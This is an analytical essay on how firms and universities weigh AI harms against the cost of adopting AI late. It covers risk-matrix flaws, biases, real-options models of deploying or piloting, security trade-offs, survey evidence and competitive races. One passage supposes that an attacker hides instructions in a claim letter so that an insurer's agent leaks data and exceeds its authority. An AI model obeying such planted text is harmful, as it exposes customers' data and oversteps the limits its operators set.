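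Universities seem increasingly worried about being late to use new technology. Uniac's *Higher Education Strategic Risk Analysis Report 2025/26* (2026) covers the strategic risk registers of 20 UK universities. The share that listed IT and digital risks rose from 47% in 2023/24 to 80% in 2025/26, and the average inherent score for these risks also rose substantially. These risks include failing to capitalise on new technology, "especially AI".

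The increase does not show how much of the worry is about AI. Uniac sorts risks into 23 themes and converts each university's scores to a common scale from 0 to 1. One theme combines slow AI adoption with ageing computer systems and delayed upgrades, so a university with failing servers would count towards the 80% even if it had no interest in AI.

A wider study, Future Campus' *AI at the Gates*, examined documents from 37 institutions in 12 countries and sorted AI risks into nine domains, including academic integrity, data security, the curriculum and the business model. Slow adoption had no domain of its own, though losing students to a university that uses AI better could count as a business model risk. Counting risks by such categories will make harms look more prominent than delay, even if university leaders worry about both.

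### Different responses to harm and delay

Companies usually respond to a harm with controls. The insurer can limit which files the agent may open, cap its payments and have an employee check each denial. Companies often respond to the risk of falling behind by deploying the agent, which creates the other three risks in the register. A risk officer who simply tries to lower the highest score will recommend launching the agent first and then look for controls on the harms that follow.

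The officer should therefore assess the launch and its controls together. Suppose the controls cost $0.3 million a year and cut the expected harm from $2.4 million to $0.7 million. The total cost is then $1 million, and the launch is worth $0.2 million a year even before any savings in wages. But the employee checks also slow payments, and faster payments were part of the attraction for customers. If the agent removes only 1.5% of the loss from falling behind, its benefit drops to $0.9 million and the launch loses $0.1 million a year.

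The officer's choice of harm figure can decide whether the company launches. Inherent harm, which is scored as if there were no controls, makes launching look worse than it would be in practice. Residual harm, which is scored with controls in place, makes launching look too safe if those controls are untested.

Deployment is one of several possible responses to inaction risk. In the foreword to the ICO's *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025), chief executive Paul Arnold describes the risk that staff lack the confidence to use AI because they don't know how to do so responsibly. The ICO gave them practical guidance, which may both encourage use and reduce harm. The insurer might hire more assessors, buy simpler software or run a pilot. A register that lists only "deploy the agent" as the response to falling behind leaves out these alternatives.

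### Other errors in the comparison

The figures above all cover one year, but companies often imagine falling behind over several years. If the $100 million loss were actually spread over five years, while the harms remained annual, the expected loss from falling behind would be $12 million a year. The agent's 2% share would be worth $0.24 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

Likelihood marks have the same problem. A data leak with a 10% chance each year has about a 41% chance of happening at least once in five years, if the years are independent. Scoring it over five years instead of one raises its likelihood mark from 2 to 3 and its score from 8 to 12. A register that scores delay over five years and harm over one will push the insurer to deploy too early. A one-year estimate may also leave out harms that take years to surface, such as a lawsuit over denials.

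The $2 million estimate for wrong denials also leaves out external harm. Suppose policyholders who never appeal would lose another $5 million. At a probability of 0.3, that adds $1.5 million of expected harm. If the register counts this harm only as possible fines or damage to reputation, the company is more likely to launch earlier than is good for society. It is more likely to launch too late if the register leaves out the benefit to customers who would be paid sooner.

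The government's toolkit deals with this better than a purely financial scale because it has a separate column for service users and citizens. At every level, the threshold for costs to citizens is a tenth of that for the organisation's own losses. An error that costs £150,000 gets a 5 if citizens bear the loss and a 3 if the department does. If a risk has several outcomes, the team may use the highest mark, so harm to outsiders can determine the score.

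Separate rows can also obscure a common cause. An attacker who hides instructions in a claim letter might make the agent both leak data and exceed its authority. If the two failures were independent, the insurer would have a 1% chance of suffering both in a year. If they always happened together, it would have a 10% chance of losing $18 million at once. The expected loss is $1.8 million in either case, so adding up the rows gives the right average but is little help in judging whether the insurer could survive a bad year.

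Emett and co-authors warn that automation can scale errors as well as efficiency. Suppose 1,000 owners of old roofs make valid claims. Human assessors who each make independent mistakes 1% of the time will wrongly deny about ten of them. An AI system with a 1% chance of a fault that rejects every old roof will also deny ten on average, but it will actually deny either none or all 1,000. If a register records only the average, the system will look no more dangerous than the assessors.

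The last of these errors is to count a benefit twice. Suppose the agent's business case includes $2 million a year in benefits, made up of $0.8 million in saved wages and $1.2 million in profit from customers who would otherwise leave. Subtracting $2.4 million of harm leaves a loss of $0.4 million. But the risk officer may have already recorded the same $1.2 million as a reduction in the risk of falling behind. If the committee adds it again, the loss becomes a gain of $0.8 million.

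An organisation's forms can make it easy to count the same benefit twice. The ICO's template for proposing a use of AI lists "reduction in risk" as a type of business value, and its corporate risk register has an entry for insufficient adoption. Nothing suggests that the ICO has counted any benefit twice, and people using the full version of the template are asked for the baseline against which a benefit will be measured. An organisation with both documents needs someone to check that the same gain does not appear in each.

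### Research on risk matrices

Even if a register included every relevant risk, multiplying marks could put them in the wrong order. In the insurer's register, wrong denials score 9, the highest of the three harms, but have the lowest expected cost.

Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give identical ratings to very different risks, a problem he called range compression, and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

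The government's own bands can produce such an error. Suppose one AI fault has a 21% chance of costing £201,000, and another has a 19% chance of costing £990,000.

| Fault | Marks | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% chance of losing £201,000 | 3 × 4 | 12 | About £42,000 |
| 19% chance of losing £990,000 | 2 × 4 | 8 | About £188,000 |

The fault with the higher score has less than a quarter of the expected loss. Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent hazards tend to do less damage. AI agents may well fit this pattern, since small mistakes in routine work are probably more common than disasters.

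Range compression is worst in the top band, which has no upper limit. On the government's financial scale, all four of the insurer's losses would get a 5 for impact, although one is $2 million and another $100 million. This makes the largest loss look too small. Which error this causes depends on the source of that loss. The company will tend to wait too long if the loss comes from falling behind, and to deploy too early if it comes from a disastrous failure of the agent.

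Cox also concluded that companies can't allocate money effectively using a matrix's categories alone. A score gives the size of a risk, but a company choosing a response also needs to know how much of that risk the response would remove and at what cost. The insurer overlooked this when it treated a score of 20 as the reason to buy a claims agent that removed 2% of the risk.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. The Journal of Petroleum Technology describes a review of 30 oil-industry papers that promoted matrices as best practice. It discusses several known flaws, including centering bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. People who don't know how likely or costly something is may score both harm and delay as 3 × 3, and the equal scores then look like evidence that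 the two risks are equal.

Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, defended the matrix in 2018, arguing that it helps people discuss risks, makes their priorities somewhat more consistent and keeps workshops on track. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and he accepts that biased or inexperienced users can produce misleading results. This is a reasonable defence of using the matrix to start a conversation, but the insurer's committee would be using it to approve a project.

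In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how people read these charts in two randomised online studies with 2,699 participants in all. In the first, people saw invented flood risks in a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger as the risks did, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered questions about the size of the risks and the effect of measures to reduce them.

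The matrices were not always better than text. People understood them better when the labels showed how steeply the scale rose, for example with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The government's toolkit uses 1 to 5, although the smallest loss in band 5 is 100 times the smallest loss in band 2.

Participants also preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood, and changing the design did not alter this. If executives have the same preference, they will give more attention to whichever entry has a 5 for impact. In the insurer's register, that entry is the risk of falling behind, so the preference would favour deployment, but it would favour caution if the entry were a catastrophic AI failure. However, the experiments tested members of the public on floods, so they are only indirect evidence about how companies choose whether to use AI.

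### How people judge harm and delay

The people who assign the scores have biases. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that managers tend to treat each decision as unique, which makes them both too cautious about risk and too optimistic about their plans.

The caution comes partly from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A manager might be asked to approve a small AI project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. If she feels each lost dollar two and a half times as strongly as a gained one, she will refuse, even though the expected gain is $0.5 million. If the company has 20 such projects with independent results, a committee that considers them one at a time may refuse them all, although approving all 20 would have an expected gain of $10 million and only about a 6% chance of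 an overall loss.

This argument is weaker if all the projects use the same AI model. A single flaw could make many of them fail together, and the chance of an overall loss would be well above 6%. The committee would then have good reason to be more cautious.

The optimism comes from what Kahneman and Lovallo call the inside view, in which people forecast from the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. Kahneman was once on a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish within about two and a half years. When asked about comparable teams, one member recalled that around 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. A claims manager who predicts that an AI agent will work by December may be making the same mistake, which pushes the insurer to deploy too early.

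A forecast of falling behind can also come from the inside view, based on an easily imagined scenario such as a rival winning over the insurer's customers with faster payments. A better estimate would start with how many customers insurers actually lost when a competitor introduced similar technology.

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more severely than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing, favours delay. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a hypothetical vaccine that could kill a child. Many were reluctant to use it even when it was less likely to kill than the disease it prevented. A director with the same bias would worry more about a new AI agent denying a valid claim than about a tired assessor denying one under the old system.

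Some of this caution may be rational for the company, since a customer can sue over a denial more easily than over an improvement the company never made. It is still a bias if the aim is to reduce total harm. Both pieces of research concern judgement in general, so they suggest how people may fill in a register but do not measure how often companies delay AI for this reason.

The wording of an entry may matter too. When the ICO relabelled its AI opportunity as a threat, it reframed a possible gain as a possible loss. If people are loss averse, the new label alone will lead them to give slow adoption more weight.

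### Possible repairs

One proposed fix is to record opportunities alongside risks. The ICO did this in its *Corporate Risk and Opportunity Register* (2021), scoring opportunities in reverse. A low score meant that the ICO was controlling a risk well or not exploiting an opportunity very well. This gives missed gains a place in the register, but the same score can be good in one row and bad in another.

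An opportunity register would not correct the insurer's main mistake either. "Lead the market in AI" could score 20 as easily as "fall behind on AI", and the insurer could again credit the claims agent with the whole amount. The company would do better to record the loss it expects with and without the project, and credit the project only with the difference. Someone other than the project's sponsor should check that figure.

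Estimates in money would avoid many of the problems with marks, but they can make guesses look precise. Nobody at the insurer knows that the agent would prevent 2% of the loss from falling behind. An honest estimate might range from 0.5% to 5%, which would put the benefit between $0.3 million and $3 million a year. With expected harm of $2.4 million, the agent is a poor choice at the low end of that range and a good one at the high end. The register should show the whole range, so the committee can ask whether a pilot would narrow it enough to justify the delay.

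## What delay costs and what waiting is worth

While a pilot runs, the insurer forgoes whatever the AI agent would have earned. Real-options theory, a branch of economics, is used to judge when that sacrifice is worthwhile. It treats the chance to invest later as an asset, much like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

### Why waiting can pay

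The usual investment rule is to go ahead when a project's expected value exceeds its cost. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) that this rule can mislead a company that can delay an investment but can't recover the money once it is spent. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) around this idea.

Suppose the insurer can install a claims system for $10 million, none of which it could recover. The system has an even chance of being worth $16 million or $6 million. Its average value is $11 million, so installing it now gains $1 million on average, and the usual rule approves. But the insurer could wait a year, watch how the system performs at other companies and install it only if it turns out well:

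0.5 × ($16 million − $10 million) = $3 million.

The option value of waiting is the difference, $2 million, which is the most the insurer should be willing to lose by delaying a year. If a year of slower claims would cost it $3 million, it should install the system now, despite an even chance of regretting it.

Waiting loses this value if the decision is easy to reverse. If the supplier promised a full refund, the insurer could install the system now, return it if it performed poorly, and make the same $3 million without the delay. Waiting also has no such value if the insurer would learn nothing new over the year.

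Companies have little reason to wait before trying an AI tool they can cancel cheaply, such as a writing tool with a monthly subscription. Dismissing experienced assessors or rebuilding the payment system around one supplier's agent is hard to reverse. Many deployment harms are also irreversible. For example, if an insurer wrongly denies a claim and pays it a year late, the family may already have sold their house.

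McDonald and Siegel found that, with plausible figures, a company should wait to invest until a project is worth twice its cost. A committee that approves any irreversible AI project with even a small expected profit will therefore often commit too early, even if its forecasts are unbiased.

### A model with three choices

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the theory to AI and adds piloting as a third choice. The model has two dates. At the first, a company deploys a system, pilots it or waits. At the second, it sees how capable and cheap the best AI on the market has become. A company that piloted or waited can then deploy or decline.

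Let m be the frontier today and M the frontier at the second date, which nobody knows yet. The company's own capability, k, covers things like clean data, trained staff and good ways of checking results. Using AI for one period earns A × k × m, where A is the importance of the work. The values of the three choices are

Deploy = Akm − I + δA(k + d)[m + ρ(E[M] − m)]

Pilot = −p + δE[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

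Wait = δE[max(AkM − I, 0)]

E is an expected value, I is the installation cost, which the company cannot recover, and δ is slightly below one because later money is worth less. A company that deploys earns money in both periods and learns d by running the system, while one that pilots pays p and learns ℓ. The last two formulas include "max" because the company can decline, so it earns at least zero at the second date.

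The remaining symbol, ρ, is the share of future progress that an installed system captures. It is high if the insurer can swap in a better model with little work, and low if the claims process is built around the quirks of one model, because the insurer may then have to redo the instructions, the tests and the links to the payment system before it can switch. Even if a supplier updates the software automatically, ρ is below one because the insurer still has to test each new version before trusting it with payments.

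Tewari sets A = 1, k = 0.8, m = 1, I = 2, δ = 0.95, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and p = 0.12. If the expected frontier is 1.8 and ρ is 0.2, deploying is worth

0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = −0.098.

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −0.098 | 0.358 |
| Pilot first | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Wait | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Best choice | Pilot | Deploy |

With these figures, deploying becomes the best choice once ρ passes about 0.48. One insurer could therefore be right to deploy and another right to hold back, even with the same forecast of AI progress, because they have designed their systems differently.

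Piloting is worth more than waiting because the company learns from it. A company that waits will find the system profitable only if the frontier passes 2.5, well above the expected 1.8. With the capability gained in a pilot, that threshold falls to 1.67. But if the company learns nothing it can use later, the pilot is worth −0.106, which makes it the worst of the three choices when ρ is 0.2. Tewari gives the example of a polished demonstration that builds no lasting capability. The insurer would gain more from learning which claims need human judgement and how to measure wrong denials, since it could use both lessons with any model.

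The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari chose them to produce distinct results. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and enterprise software, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of the firm's investments. An investor in AI suppliers might prefer customers to commit early, so the firm's interest doesn't obviously favour the paper's main conclusion. That interest fits better with the advice to keep experimenting and to buy systems with replaceable parts.

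### Why faster progress can justify delay

Suppose the company learns that AI will improve faster than it thought, and raises the expected frontier from 1.8 to 2.4. With ρ at 0.2, the value of deploying now rises from −0.098 to 0.016, so the project is now profitable and the company would approve it under the usual investment rule. But the value of piloting rises from 0.117 to 0.726, and its advantage over deploying now more than triples.

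The reason is that a company that deploys now captures only a fifth of the extra progress, while one that runs a pilot first can later install a system that includes all of it. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. The paradox doesn't arise for a company that can upgrade easily. When ρ is 0.9, deploying now is worth 0.947 and is still the best choice.

Uncertainty, like fast progress, favours companies that haven't committed yet. If the average forecast stays at 1.8 but the range of possible outcomes widens, a company that has waited can install AI if the frontier turns out high and choose not to if it turns out low. A company that has already deployed is exposed to both the better and the worse outcomes, which cancel out on average in this model.

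In another version of the model, a company can adopt AI at any moment instead of only at two dates. It should then wait until the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + gβ − r = 0.

Here g is the frontier's expected annual growth, r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility of progress. With Tewari's values of 2.5% for g and 10% for r, the project must be worth about 1.9 times its cost if σ is 20%, and about 2.9 times its cost if σ is 40%. The first figure is close to McDonald and Siegel's rule of two.

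### Adding the cost of delay and the harm of haste

So far the company loses nothing by delaying except the income from the system. Tewari allows for competition by subtracting a delay cost from the values of piloting and waiting. Let c be that cost, the same for both. When ρ is 0.2, deploying becomes the best choice once

0.117 − c < −0.098, or c > 0.215.

That is about 27% of what the system would earn in its first period. Below that level, the fear of falling behind is well founded but doesn't justify deploying immediately.

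Above that level, the company still loses 0.098 by deploying, but less than it would lose otherwise. Deploying makes sense only if the company would also suffer the delay cost by never adopting AI, as an insurer would if its existing customers left for faster rivals. If the company could avoid the loss by dropping the project, it should do so.

The delay cost, c, must also leave out the income the company forgoes while it waits, because the formula for deploying already includes it. A sponsor who adds saved wages to c counts them twice. A risk register can also lead to this mistake.

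Tewari's model has no term for harm, so the next step is an extension of it. Let h be the extra expected harm from deploying now instead of piloting first. When ρ is 0.8, piloting becomes the better choice once

0.358 − h < 0.117, or h > 0.241.

Only harm that the pilot would avoid belongs in h. If an agent will deny one claim in 200 whether or not the insurer tests it first, those denials may be a reason never to deploy it, but testing won't reduce the rate.

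With both terms, deploying now beats piloting if

value of deploying − value of piloting + c − h > 0.

This puts the two risks from the start of the process into one calculation, in the same unit but with opposite signs. When ρ is 0.8, a delay cost of 0.1 would raise the tolerable extra harm from 0.241 to 0.341. Whether the company counts all of h depends partly on how much of the harm falls on other people.

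The model probably undervalues pilots in high-stakes work. In the model, what a company learns from a pilot is a known addition to its capability, but Tewari acknowledges that a real pilot may also reveal whether the use is viable at all. For example, an insurer that does not know whether its agent will reject every old roof has more to learn from a pilot than ℓ measures.

### When better AI is a reason to use less of it

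A company in Tewari's model holds back because a better system is coming, but Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, describes one that holds back even after the better system has arrived. Companies often give more capable AI wider access to their data and systems and let it make more decisions. If their security controls are weak, an attacker who takes over the AI gains that access too. Choi shows that a company with weak controls should therefore sometimes use less AI when the AI improves, which he calls a deployment paradox.

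The company chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the company has prepared its workflows, and λ is how severe a break-in would be. The first two terms are the benefits of AI less the cost of reorganising around it. The third is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the damage, λαθ. Damage grows with capability because Choi assumes that the company gives better AI more access.

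Once λθ is above one, it pays the company to spend on security, and the best level of deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

Capability raises this level through θ and lowers it through the square root. When λ is greater than one, the square root has the larger effect until θ reaches λ. Choi calculates the best level for several industries, with μ set at 2:

| Capability (θ) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
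|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (λ = 0.71) | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Financial services (λ = 1.25) | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.84 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| Healthcare (λ = 2.00) | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.68 |

In healthcare, raising AI capability from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the benefit of each unit of deployment but 1.17 to its security burden, so the best level of deployment falls. Retailers have less to lose from a security breach and should always use more AI as it improves.

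Choi based the values of λ on IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in 2024, which ranged from $3.48 million in retail to $9.77 million in healthcare. These values rank the industries by severity, but they aren't estimates of how much AI a real hospital should use. Most of the other numbers are illustrative.

A company may also be right to refuse an upgrade. In the model, the value of a financial firm's AI falls slightly, from 1.76 to 1.69, when the firm moves from a capability of 0.5 to 2, but an upgrade to 3 would be worthwhile. A firm may therefore be acting sensibly when it turns down a modest improvement and accepts a large one two years later, even if it looks inconsistent or slow.

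In Choi's model, however, waiting helps a company mainly when it uses the time to improve its controls. A hospital that postpones AI for a year without improving its controls will face much the same problem afterwards, unless AI has improved enough to outweigh it. If the hospital halved λ by limiting what an intruder could reach, its best level of deployment at a capability of 2 would rise from 1.00 to 2.17.

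The result depends on the assumption that better AI gets more access. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but accepts that such surveys don't show access rising with capability. If a company gives each system only the access its task requires, the paradox weakens or disappears. The model also leaves out both competition and AI that helps defend a network, either of which could make wider deployment more attractive.

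### What companies report gaining

To use either model, a company needs some idea of what it loses by delaying. That loss consists of the income it forgoes in the meantime and any lasting damage to its position, such as customers who don't come back. Research so far covers the forgone income much better than the lasting damage.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%. If that gain built up evenly over the three years, a firm that started a year late would be only about 0.1% behind.

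The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the gain so far. If they are right, companies that delay will give up more than they have until now. Expectations varied widely, with 60% expecting no effect and 12% expecting a gain above 5%. A company in the second group has much more to lose by waiting.

These gains are self-reported, so an executive may credit AI with sales that would have come anyway, or fail to notice an hour saved here and there. The averages are also rough, because executives chose from broad ranges and the researchers counted any gain above 5% as 7.5%. But executives in these surveys have forecast their own firms' sales and employment fairly accurately in the past. The small gains may also reflect light use, since the executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

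The consultancy PwC (2026) surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories. Of these, 12% said AI had both raised revenue and lowered costs in the past year, while 56% said it had done neither. AI had lowered costs at 26% of the companies and raised them at 22%. Yet when asked which question worried them most, the chief executives most often chose whether they were transforming fast enough to keep up with technology, including AI.

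PwC, which sells help with AI projects, concludes that companies should deploy AI more widely. It found that 44% of the successful 12% had applied AI extensively to their products, services and experiences, compared with 17% of the others. PwC adjusted for factors such as size and sector, but companies whose early projects made money would have extended them, so their success could have led to the wide use.

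Even estimates of how many companies use AI differ widely between surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a US Census Bureau survey from the same winter, puts the share at 18% of American firms, while Yotzov and colleagues put it at 78%. The Census figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. The questions also differed, since Yotzov and colleagues listed technologies that included robotics and counted any firm that ticked at least one.

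According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI in November 2025, from using it in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function. TechInformed reports that the old series had reached about 10% before the new one began at around 18%. A director who compared the two figures would think that AI use had nearly doubled within weeks. A board will probably feel late if it hears 78%, but may feel it has plenty of time if it hears 18%.

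### What researchers have measured

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms that use AI more broadly perform better commercially. But successful firms may simply have more money and better managers for AI projects, so this doesn't show what a slower firm would gain by copying them. In the British data, Yotzov and colleagues found AI use more common at larger and more productive firms. In the US, however, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

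Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4%, using data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. To reduce the bias that arises if successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, they predicted each European firm's use of AI from that of similar American firms. A European firm's success is unlikely to have caused AI adoption in America, so this removes much of the bias. The estimate could still be too high if the industries that adopted AI were also improving on both continents for other reasons.

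The 4% gain and the much smaller 0.29% that executives reported measure different things. The 4% is the effect of adoption on firms that adopt, while the 0.29% is the average effect on sales per employee over three particular years across all firms, including the 31% that used no AI.

American factories did much worse at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data from 2017 and 2021, before the spread of generative AI, to score each factory on how intensively it used AI. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower productivity (output relative to all inputs, including machinery), after accounting for size, equipment, management and other technology.

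McElheran and colleagues then tested whether using AI caused the loss by comparing factories where managers did and did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. The estimated loss grew to about 44%. This figure applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, and the researchers don't regard it as typical. It also rests on the assumption that AI expertise is linked to a factory's productivity only through its use of AI, which is hard to verify.

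Factories that used AI lost productivity because they held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Older factories also abandoned management practices that had worked well for them, which accounts for roughly half of their lost productivity. Over the following years, early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. But these growth figures cover only businesses that survived, and a company deciding whether to adopt AI doesn't know whether it will be one of them.

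Economists call this pattern of loss followed by growth a productivity J-curve. If every adopter has to go through the same dip, a company that starts earlier recovers earlier. Waiting helps if later technology is easier to install or if others' mistakes show how to avoid the dip. The abandoned management practices suggest that at least part of the loss is avoidable, and a pilot in one factory might reveal the problem before it spreads to the others.

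An experiment on 515 fast-growing startups also suggests that learning is valuable. In the experiment, described by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the startups received access to leading AI models and technical training. A random group also received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and generated 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. Since every startup had the technology, the difference came from knowing where to use it. The experiment is therefore evidence for the ℓ in Tewari's model more than for early deployment, and the examples existed only because other firms had already adopted AI.

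None of these studies compares adopting now with adopting later at the same company, so they can't show how much a company loses by waiting. Suppose a manufacturer gains 4% in productivity from AI. If it would get the same 4% as soon as it adopted, it would lose one year of that gain by waiting a year. If early adopters keep pulling ahead, the loss grows every year. Waiting is easier to justify in the first case than in the second, but the evidence doesn't yet show which is correct.

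### How quickly agents are improving

Most of this research also covers weaker AI than companies can buy now, because AI agents have improved sharply since it was done. The performance data on American factories end in 2022, and both executive surveys were complete by January 2026.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

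This seems to support the decision to wait. An insurer that rebuilt its claims department around the agents of October 2025 would have paid the full cost of installing a system that might now be obsolete. An insurer that spent the year cleaning its data and testing small uses could now install an agent that scores more than 16 times as high.

The same numbers are a reason to hurry. When agents failed at nearly every project, a company lost very little by not having them. Now that they succeed at two in five, it loses much more each month, and so does a company that has agents but hasn't learned to use them.

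Tewari's formulas can represent both arguments. Suppose the frontier has already reached 1.8 and stops there, with the other figures unchanged. Deploying is worth 1.15, piloting 0.03 and waiting nothing. Now suppose the company expects a further 80% improvement and ρ is 0.2. Deploying is worth 1.42, but piloting is worth at least 1.67. Past progress therefore favours deployment, while expected progress favours a pilot if the company can't upgrade easily. The index measures past progress and is only weak evidence of future progress. Its score can't rise sixteenfold again because it can't exceed 100%, though agents may keep getting cheaper and more reliable.

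Success rates also differ between models. Anthropic reports a rate of about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company tied to either would have an agent that succeeds about half as often as the best one, which is a good reason to pay for a system that can switch models.

Companies can't infer much about harm from a high score. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five, and the index doesn't measure how much damage each failure would do. A client can send back a poor design before using it, but a policyholder whose claim an agent wrongly refused may never learn of the mistake.

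The insurer could learn more by testing the agent on several thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. The test would cost little and put no customer at risk, and the insurer could repeat it whenever a better model appeared. Tewari advises companies to decide in advance which results will lead to deployment and which will end the project, because a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense.

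## How competition changes a firm's decision

Tewari's delay cost is a fixed number that leaves out how rivals react to one another. It covers what a company may miss by adopting AI late, such as customers, rights to data, influence over standards and scarce specialists who can install the systems. Rivals get most of these things instead, so for society their gains offset much of the company's loss.

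### The condition for deploying early

Let g be what a company gains by deploying now instead of piloting first, before counting competition or harm. As before, c is the delay cost and h the extra harm that a pilot would have prevented. Let s be the share of that harm the company bears. The company deploys now if

g + c > sh.

Society counts all of the harm, but only the part of the delay cost that nobody else gains. If q is that part, as a share of c, deploying now is better for everyone together if

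g + qc > h.

Suppose the insurer would lose $1 million in profit by waiting. If its rivals would gain $900,000 of that and spend the rest on signing up its customers, q is 0.1.

For the easily upgraded system in the previous section, g is 0.241. With no delay cost, an insurer that bears 30% of the harm deploys now if

0.241 > 0.3h, or h < 0.80.

With no rival involved, the insurer will accept harm up to about what the system earns in its first period, which is more than three times the social limit of 0.241. If the harm is 0.5, the insurer has a net gain of 0.091 while other people lose 0.35.

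Competition widens the gap between the insurer's limit and the social limit. If the insurer's delay cost is 0.1 and rivals gain all of it, the insurer's limit rises to 1.14, while the social limit stays at 0.241.

The condition can also make a company deploy too slowly, because g leaves out benefits to other people. Suppose early deployment is worth 0.7 to policyholders who get their money sooner, and there is no delay cost. The social limit rises to 0.941 while the insurer's limit stays at 0.80. If the harm is 0.9, the insurer will hold back a system that society would be better off having.

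### When every firm would prefer to avoid the race

Suppose two insurers face this choice. If only one deploys, it takes business worth 0.1 from the other, and if both deploy, neither takes any. Each system causes harm of 1, of which its owner bears 0.3. The table shows what one insurer gains compared with the case where both pilot.

| | Rival pilots | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pilots | 0 | −0.1 |
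| Insurer deploys | 0.041 | −0.059 |

Whatever the rival does, the insurer is better off by 0.041 if it deploys. The rival reasons the same way, so both deploy and both lose 0.059, although neither would have lost anything if both had piloted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises when

g < sh < g + c,

which here means a harm between 0.80 and 1.14. Above 1.14, both insurers pilot without any agreement. Below 0.80, both deploy and neither regrets it, though outsiders may lose a great deal. Companies that want someone to stop the race are therefore in the middle range, and their silence doesn't show that a race is harmless.

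The game changes if customers ignore fast payment until one insurer has established it. Deploying first then wins no business, but an insurer left behind still loses 0.1. Each insurer therefore prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is piloting or deploying. A credible public promise to test first could keep both piloting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise isn't enough because each insurer gains by breaking it. The insurers would need a penalty or a rule, and a private agreement between competitors to hold back a product may break competition law.

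Facing the same choice with every new generation of AI can also help. An insurer that goes beyond piloting while its rival holds back gains 0.041 once, but may then lose 0.059 in each later round because the rival no longer holds back. A patient insurer would therefore keep piloting, provided it can see what its rival is doing.

### Game models of AI races

Most formal work on AI races concerns the companies that develop AI, which may gain much more from being first than an insurer would. Much of it builds on *To Regulate or Not*, which The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts first circulated in 2019. In each round of their game, developers choose between safe work, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe work, which is faster but may end in a setback. Faster developers take a larger share of each round's income, and the one that finishes first wins a prize.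 The prize can make unsafe work attractive to each developer even when that work makes a harmful outcome more likely.

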